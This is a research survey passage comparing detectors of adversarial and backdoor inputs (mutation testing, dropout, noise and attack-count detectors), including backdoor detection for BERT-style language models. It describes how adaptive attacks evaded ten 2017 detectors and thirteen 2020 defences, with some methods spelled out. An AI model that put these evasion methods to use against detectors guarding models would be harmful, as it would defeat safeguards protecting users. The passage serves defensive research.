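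Detectors that use a network's internal features also transfer unevenly between attacks. In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) attached a small detector network to a middle layer of an image classifier. On ten classes of ImageNet, a detector trained on FGSM was 89% accurate on FGSM but only 61% accurate on the version of DeepFool that uses straight-line distance (chance is 50%). Detectors trained on DeepFool worked well on all the other attacks. On CIFAR10, however, DeepFool detectors transferred poorly, so good transfer between attacks on one dataset may not hold on another.

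The strength of the attack matters as well as its type. Metzen and colleagues found that detectors trained on large changes did poorly on small ones, while detectors trained on small changes did reasonably well on large ones. This suggests training on weak attacks, but their signal can be too faint to learn from. For one version of BIM on ImageNet, a detector trained on the smallest changes did no better than guessing, whereas one trained on changes three times as large was 78% accurate on the smallest.

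*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reports the same weakness in a detector by Gong and colleagues, a separate network trained on clean and adversarial images. It missed changes smaller than those in its training data, and when trained on FGSM, it also failed to detect JSMA. Small changes are still difficult for some newer detectors. In *USAD* (2026), a statistical detector called SAMMD caught only 75.8% of BIM inputs with small changes on ImageNet, although the paper's own combined method caught all of them.

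A detector trained on prediction changes from mutants would probably have similar trouble. With Gaussian fuzzing on CIFAR10, for example, a detector trained only on clean and DeepFool inputs might set its threshold halfway between the two groups' average label change rates, at about 24%. It would then miss most black-box inputs, whose average rate Wang and colleagues measured at 13.75%. A threshold calculated from clean images avoids this problem.

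### Decision rules in newer detectors

Several detectors from 2025 and 2026 still compare a single number with a threshold. With one threshold of 0.1, the masking method of Li and colleagues was more than 75% accurate on most attacks, but not on BIM or on an attack that changes a single pixel. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* gives a rule for approximating the threshold from how much noise changes the predictions for clean images.

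*Backdoor Samples Detection* (2025) detects backdoor inputs to language models without a trained detector. It alters the text and checks how consistently the model's probabilities change, because these changes vary less for backdoor inputs than for clean ones. It does not need access to the model's weights or examples of attacks. In tests on nine types of attack, it beat other methods with the same restrictions.

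*Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (2026) describes EffiMAP as perturbing both the model and the input, then ranking inputs by how much the prediction changes. Developers use the ranking to decide which test inputs to examine first, so the method doesn't need a cut-off between clean and adversarial inputs.

### What each method needs

The table compares the two trained detectors with MMT using stored mutants.

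| | MMT | BDMMT | Noise detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detects | Adversarial inputs | Backdoor inputs | Adversarial inputs |
| Examples for set-up | Clean inputs | Clean texts, plus backdoor texts made from them | Clean images and adversarial ones from at least one attack |
| Retraining the classifier | None | Three times | Optional, on noisy images |
| Extra models to store | 500 mutants | 3 retrained models and 300 mutants | None |
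| Extra model runs per input | Varies | 303 | 50 |

With NAI, the sequential test in Wang and colleagues' MMT used fewer than 90 mutants on average for an adversarial input, but a clean input whose label never changes takes 233 on CIFAR10 and 320 on MNIST. So MMT may use about as many runs as BDMMT if most inputs are clean.

BDMMT could also save some runs by stopping after the first retrained model and its 100 mutants if their vector already triggers an alarm. A clean text would still need all 303 runs.

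Each run also takes much more computation for BDMMT, because BERT is far larger than the image classifiers Wang and colleagues tested. Wei and colleagues say that checking a text does not take too much time, but they give no timings. Without shortcuts, checking a text takes about 300 times as much computation as running the original model alone.

Storage can also be a burden. The part of BERT that the mutations affect has about 85.5 million weights, so 300 full copies at four bytes per weight would take up about 103 gigabytes. The defender could save most of this space by storing only the changes, which for NAI means listing the roughly 4,150 neurons with reversed signs for each copy.

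### The cut-off on a trained detector's output

A trained detector still needs a cut-off on its score, which Huang and colleagues set to give a false positive rate of 5%. Wei and colleagues report only one pair of rates for each test, so it is unclear whether a stricter cut-off would have reduced the 17.7% false positive rate on AG News. It might have, since the detector caught every backdoor input in that test, and those inputs may have scored well above the cut-off.

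For BDMMT, the defender could score a set of clean texts, take the highest of each text's three scores, and set the cut-off at the 95th percentile of those maximums. This would limit false alarms to about 5% overall, even with three vectors checked per text. It needs no new attack examples and leaves the network unchanged. But if the detector gives a new kind of attack the same scores as clean texts, no cut-off can separate them.

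## Detection when the attacker knows the detector

Wang and colleagues tested MMT against attacks that other researchers had designed before it existed. An attacker who knows about a detector can use existing attacks or look for a better one, so results on attacks designed without knowledge of the detector are only an upper limit on the protection it gives.

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence. According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), the attacker designs it after the defence is final, and only the threat model (the agreed limits on the attacker, such as the size of the change) restricts it. The paper also recommends scoring a defence by the best attack on each image, not the best attack overall. Suppose a detector catches attack A on half of the images and attack B on the other half. Each attack has a detection rate of 50%, but an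 attacker who picks the right one for each image always evades detection.

### What the attacker has to achieve

To get past a threshold on the label change rate (LCR), an attacker needs a small change that makes the original model and nearly all of its mutants give the same wrong label. With neuron activation inverse (NAI) on MNIST and ρ = 1, the threshold is 4.41%, so only about 22 of 500 mutants can give a different label from the original model. In the simple model of the LCR used earlier, this means the input's margin must be at least 1.7 times the typical shift a mutation causes.

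An adversarial input does not have to lie near the model's decision boundary. DeepFool's inputs do because the attack looks for the smallest change that alters the label. In *Attack as Defense*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2021) ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on 100 images each from MNIST and CIFAR10, and raised its confidence setting from 0 to 8 to push the inputs farther past the boundary. The average change grew from 1.71 to 2.53 on MNIST and from 0.41 to 0.99 on CIFAR10. They list the setting in Wang and colleagues' experiments as 0, which produces inputs that only just cross the boundary.

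An attacker facing a trained detector must instead make the whole prediction-change vector resemble that of a clean input. This can be harder than evading a threshold, because the detector may learn to reject unusually stable predictions as well as unstable ones. But the detector is also a classifier, so the attacker can try to fool it and the original model as a single system.

### Ten detectors in 2017

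Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers. They considered an attacker who is unaware of the detector, one who knows everything about it, and one who knows the method but not the trained detector or its exact training data. The attacker with full knowledge got past all ten. Five detectors added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. Even against the unaware attacker, six performed much worse than their developers had believed.

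Three of the ten detectors used a neural network trained to recognise adversarial inputs. The table compares them with the dropout detector of Feinman and colleagues, which switches off random neurons and is the most similar to MMT. The last two columns give the average size of a successful change, measured as straight-line distance.

| Detector and data | Flagged, unaware attacker | Change needed, no detector | Change needed, detector known |
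|---|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class, MNIST | 98.5% | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate network, MNIST | 98% | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Network on internal features, CIFAR10 | 81% | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Dropout, MNIST | 75% | 2.05 | 3.68 |
| Dropout, CIFAR10 | 95% | about 0.2 | 1.1 |

The trained networks did best on MNIST when the attacker was unaware of them, but Carlini and Wagner rank them as the least effective overall. Keeping the detector's parameters secret hardly helped. An attacker who trained a separate copy of the extra-class detector on different data succeeded 98% of the time. This matched the success rate against an unprotected model, and the changes to the inputs were only 4% larger.

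The dropout detector runs the network about 30 times and measures how much the class probabilities vary:

U(x) = average of ‖Fᵣ(x)‖² − ‖average of Fᵣ(x)‖²

Here Fᵣ(x) is the list of class probabilities from run r. If two runs give (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4), U is 0.67 − 0.625 = 0.045, which is above the threshold of 0.02 used on MNIST. Neither run changes the label, so the detector, like BDMMT, picks up changes that the LCR misses.

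Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the inputs. They attributed this to how they had combined the attacker's two goals, since the two quantities varied on very different scales. They then searched for inputs that many randomly thinned networks would all assign to the target class, and succeeded 98% of the time. On MNIST, the changes were almost large enough for people to notice. On CIFAR10, they were about five times as large as before but still imperceptible.

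Carlini and Wagner nevertheless called this the only detector they had not completely broken, and they considered randomisation the most promising direction for future work. An attacker who can't predict which neurons will be switched off has to fool networks they have not seen, which is about as hard as attacking a model whose weights are secret.

MMT with stored mutants has less of this advantage, because an attacker who obtained the mutants would know which models to fool. Making new mutants for every input would restore the randomness, but is too slow for a deployed detector. Even then, an attacker who has the original model can make mutants with the same operator, and an input that fools nearly all of the attacker's mutants would probably fool most of the defender's too.

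### Thirteen defences in 2020

By 2020, most researchers who proposed a defence also tested it against adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) bypassed all thirteen defences they examined from leading machine-learning conferences, although nearly all had already been tested this way. Passing its own developers' adaptive tests is therefore weak evidence that a detector works, especially if they tried only one kind of attack.

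Roth and colleagues' detector, one of the thirteen, adds noise to an image and measures how the class scores change. Tramèr and colleagues split its suspicion score into two parts. One is large if noise often changes the label, as with Carlini-Wagner inputs, which lie close to the decision boundary. The other is large if the model is unusually confident, as with PGD inputs. An adversarial image can keep both parts small if its class scores match those of a clean image from another class.

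With images made this way, the detection rate fell from the reported 71.4% to 17%. A version with ten kinds of noise detected only 10%, because running more tests at the same overall false positive rate requires a looser threshold for each. When the attack also took the noise into account, the detector detected none of the images.

A different defence, which used one detector per class and trained them on inputs altered specifically to fool them, resisted attack better. At a false positive rate of 5%, Tramèr and colleagues reduced its accuracy under attack from 30% to 11% when a separate classifier assigned the label, and from 55% to 37% when the detectors assigned it themselves. They thought a stronger attack was unlikely to lower these figures much further. Training a detector against attacks aimed at it can therefore provide some protection, although 37% is still lower than the accuracy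 ordinary adversarial training achieves.

### Are many models harder to fool than one?

Chen and colleagues argue that these failures are weak evidence against MMT or their own method, graph-guided testing (GGT). They say the broken detectors mostly relied on a single model, so an attacker could easily add the detector's criterion to the attack's objective. They argue that an attacker facing many models has to fool most of them at once.

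How much this helps depends on whether the models make the same mistakes. Suppose an adversarial input has a 60% chance of fooling each of 100 extra models. If their mistakes are independent, about 40 models will disagree with the original, and a detector with a 5% threshold will almost certainly flag the input. If the models always fail together, there is a 60% chance that all 100 are fooled and the detector misses the input.

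Mutants are closer to the second case, because their decision boundaries are so similar to the original model's. The argument is stronger for GGT's pruned models, which differ more. But models that differ more also disagree more often on clean images, which raises the threshold, so the attacker doesn't have to fool as many of them.

The earlier evaluations also covered defences that use more than one model. The dropout detector compares many random versions of a network, and three of the thirteen defences evaluated in 2020 combined several networks. One of these trained its networks to differ from one another, and its reported accuracy under attack was 48.4%. Tramèr and colleagues lowered this to 26% by tripling the attack's step size, to 10% by also running it for 250 steps, and to 0% by repeating it and adding a different attack. Another defence gave each network a different task, and its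 accuracy fell from 57% to under 5%. Both systems combined the networks' outputs to choose a label and did not use disagreement to flag adversarial inputs, so the results weaken the argument but do not settle it for GGT.

The mutation papers provide little evidence on whether detection works against an attacker who knows the detector. Chen and colleagues tested high-confidence inputs, but no attack designed to fool their pruned models. Zhao and colleagues write that the MMT paper did not consider adaptive attacks, so it is unclear whether the method would withstand them. Jingyi Wang and Jun Sun, two of MMT's developers, co-wrote that assessment. Jin and colleagues give AUROCs for Carlini-Wagner inputs, but that attack is not designed to fool the mutants.

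For backdoor inputs, the attacker's task is reversed, because BDMMT flags predictions that are too stable. An attacker would want a trigger that produces the target class but leaves the prediction about as unstable as a clean text's. Someone who controls the training data may be able to create such a trigger. Wei and colleagues' detection rates for character, word, sentence and style triggers don't measure how well BDMMT would detect it.

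### Attack as defence

Zhao and colleagues' own detector, A2D, attacks each incoming input and counts the steps needed to change its label. An adversarial input near the boundary should take fewer steps than a clean one. The team first estimated the smallest change that would flip the label. On MNIST, this change averaged 3.56 for clean images and at most 0.11 for each of four attacks. But the estimate took about 450 seconds per image, whereas counting attack steps takes a fraction of a second.

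They compared A2D with MMT on the models Wang and colleagues used. The table shows results for the version of A2D that counts steps of the basic iterative method (BIM). Its threshold was set to pass at least as many clean images as MMT. "Runs" means mutants for MMT and attack steps for A2D.

| | MNIST: MMT | MNIST: A2D | CIFAR10: MMT | CIFAR10: A2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial inputs flagged | 96.4% | 99.8% | 90.6% | 93.0% |
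| Runs per adversarial input | 66 | 16 | 67 | 14 |
| Runs per clean input | 463 | 148 | 376 | 65 |
| Time per run | 3.6 ms | 2.1 ms | 79 ms | 16 ms |

A2D also had the higher AUROC in all nine comparisons, by 0.004 to 0.038. Its speed advantage on MNIST is less clear, because loading took 3 of the 3.6 milliseconds MMT needed for each mutant. With the mutants already in memory, MMT would take about 0.28 seconds per clean image, compared with 0.31 for A2D.

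Zhao and colleagues also compared a threshold with a trained detector on the same measurements. They counted the steps each of four attacks took on each input. The threshold rule flagged an input if at least two of the four counts were more than 1.28 standard deviations below the clean average. The trained detector found the 100 most similar examples in a stored set of clean and adversarial inputs, and flagged the input if most of them were adversarial. In each cell, the first number is the average percentage of adversarial inputs flagged and the second is the percentage of clean inputs flagged.

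| Data | Threshold rule | Trained detector |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.7 / 5.2 | 99.6 / 1.9 |
| CIFAR10 | 86.6 / 9.8 | 92.7 / 7.6 |
| ImageNet | 98.3 / 11.8 | 95.8 / 10.8 |

The trained detector outperformed the threshold on MNIST and CIFAR10, but it was trained on the same attacks used to test it, whereas the threshold needed only clean inputs. The type of classifier also affected the results. On MNIST, a support vector machine with default settings passed only 64% of clean inputs and caught 78% of adversarial ones.

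Unlike the MMT paper, *Attack as Defense* includes adaptive tests. Zhao and colleagues considered an attack that directly increases the number of steps A2D needs, but dismissed it as infeasible because the step count has no usable gradient. That may be too optimistic. Tramèr and colleagues defeated thirteen defences, one of which also counted attack steps, though it flagged inputs that needed too many rather than too few. They evaded it without a gradient for the count by searching between a confident adversarial image and the original for a point that passed every check.

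The attack that Zhao and colleagues did test raises the Carlini-Wagner confidence setting from 0 to 20. On MNIST, A2D caught every adversarial input up to a setting of 15 and missed about 3% at 20. A second detector, which detects large changes, caught the rest. On CIFAR10, they tested A2D only on an adversarially trained model. The attack fooled that model 72% of the time at a setting of 0, but never more than 3% of the time once they added A2D.

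These tests leave room for a stronger attack. In the MNIST example shown for a setting of 20, the change was 3.87, less than half of the 8.4 allowed. There is also no reported result for A2D alone on an ordinary CIFAR10 model, where it may be much weaker. At a setting of only 8, BIM needed an average of 34.4 steps to change the label of an adversarial CIFAR10 image, just under the A2D threshold of 35 used in the comparison with MMT. The two figures probably come from different models, but they suggest that many such inputs would pass.

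The journal version, *Attack as Detection* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024), repeats the adaptive tests and extends the method to backdoor inputs. These are harder than clean inputs to push into another class, so the method uses a separate rule for them, based on the values of internal neurons after a fixed number of attack steps. The adaptive tests cover only adversarial inputs.
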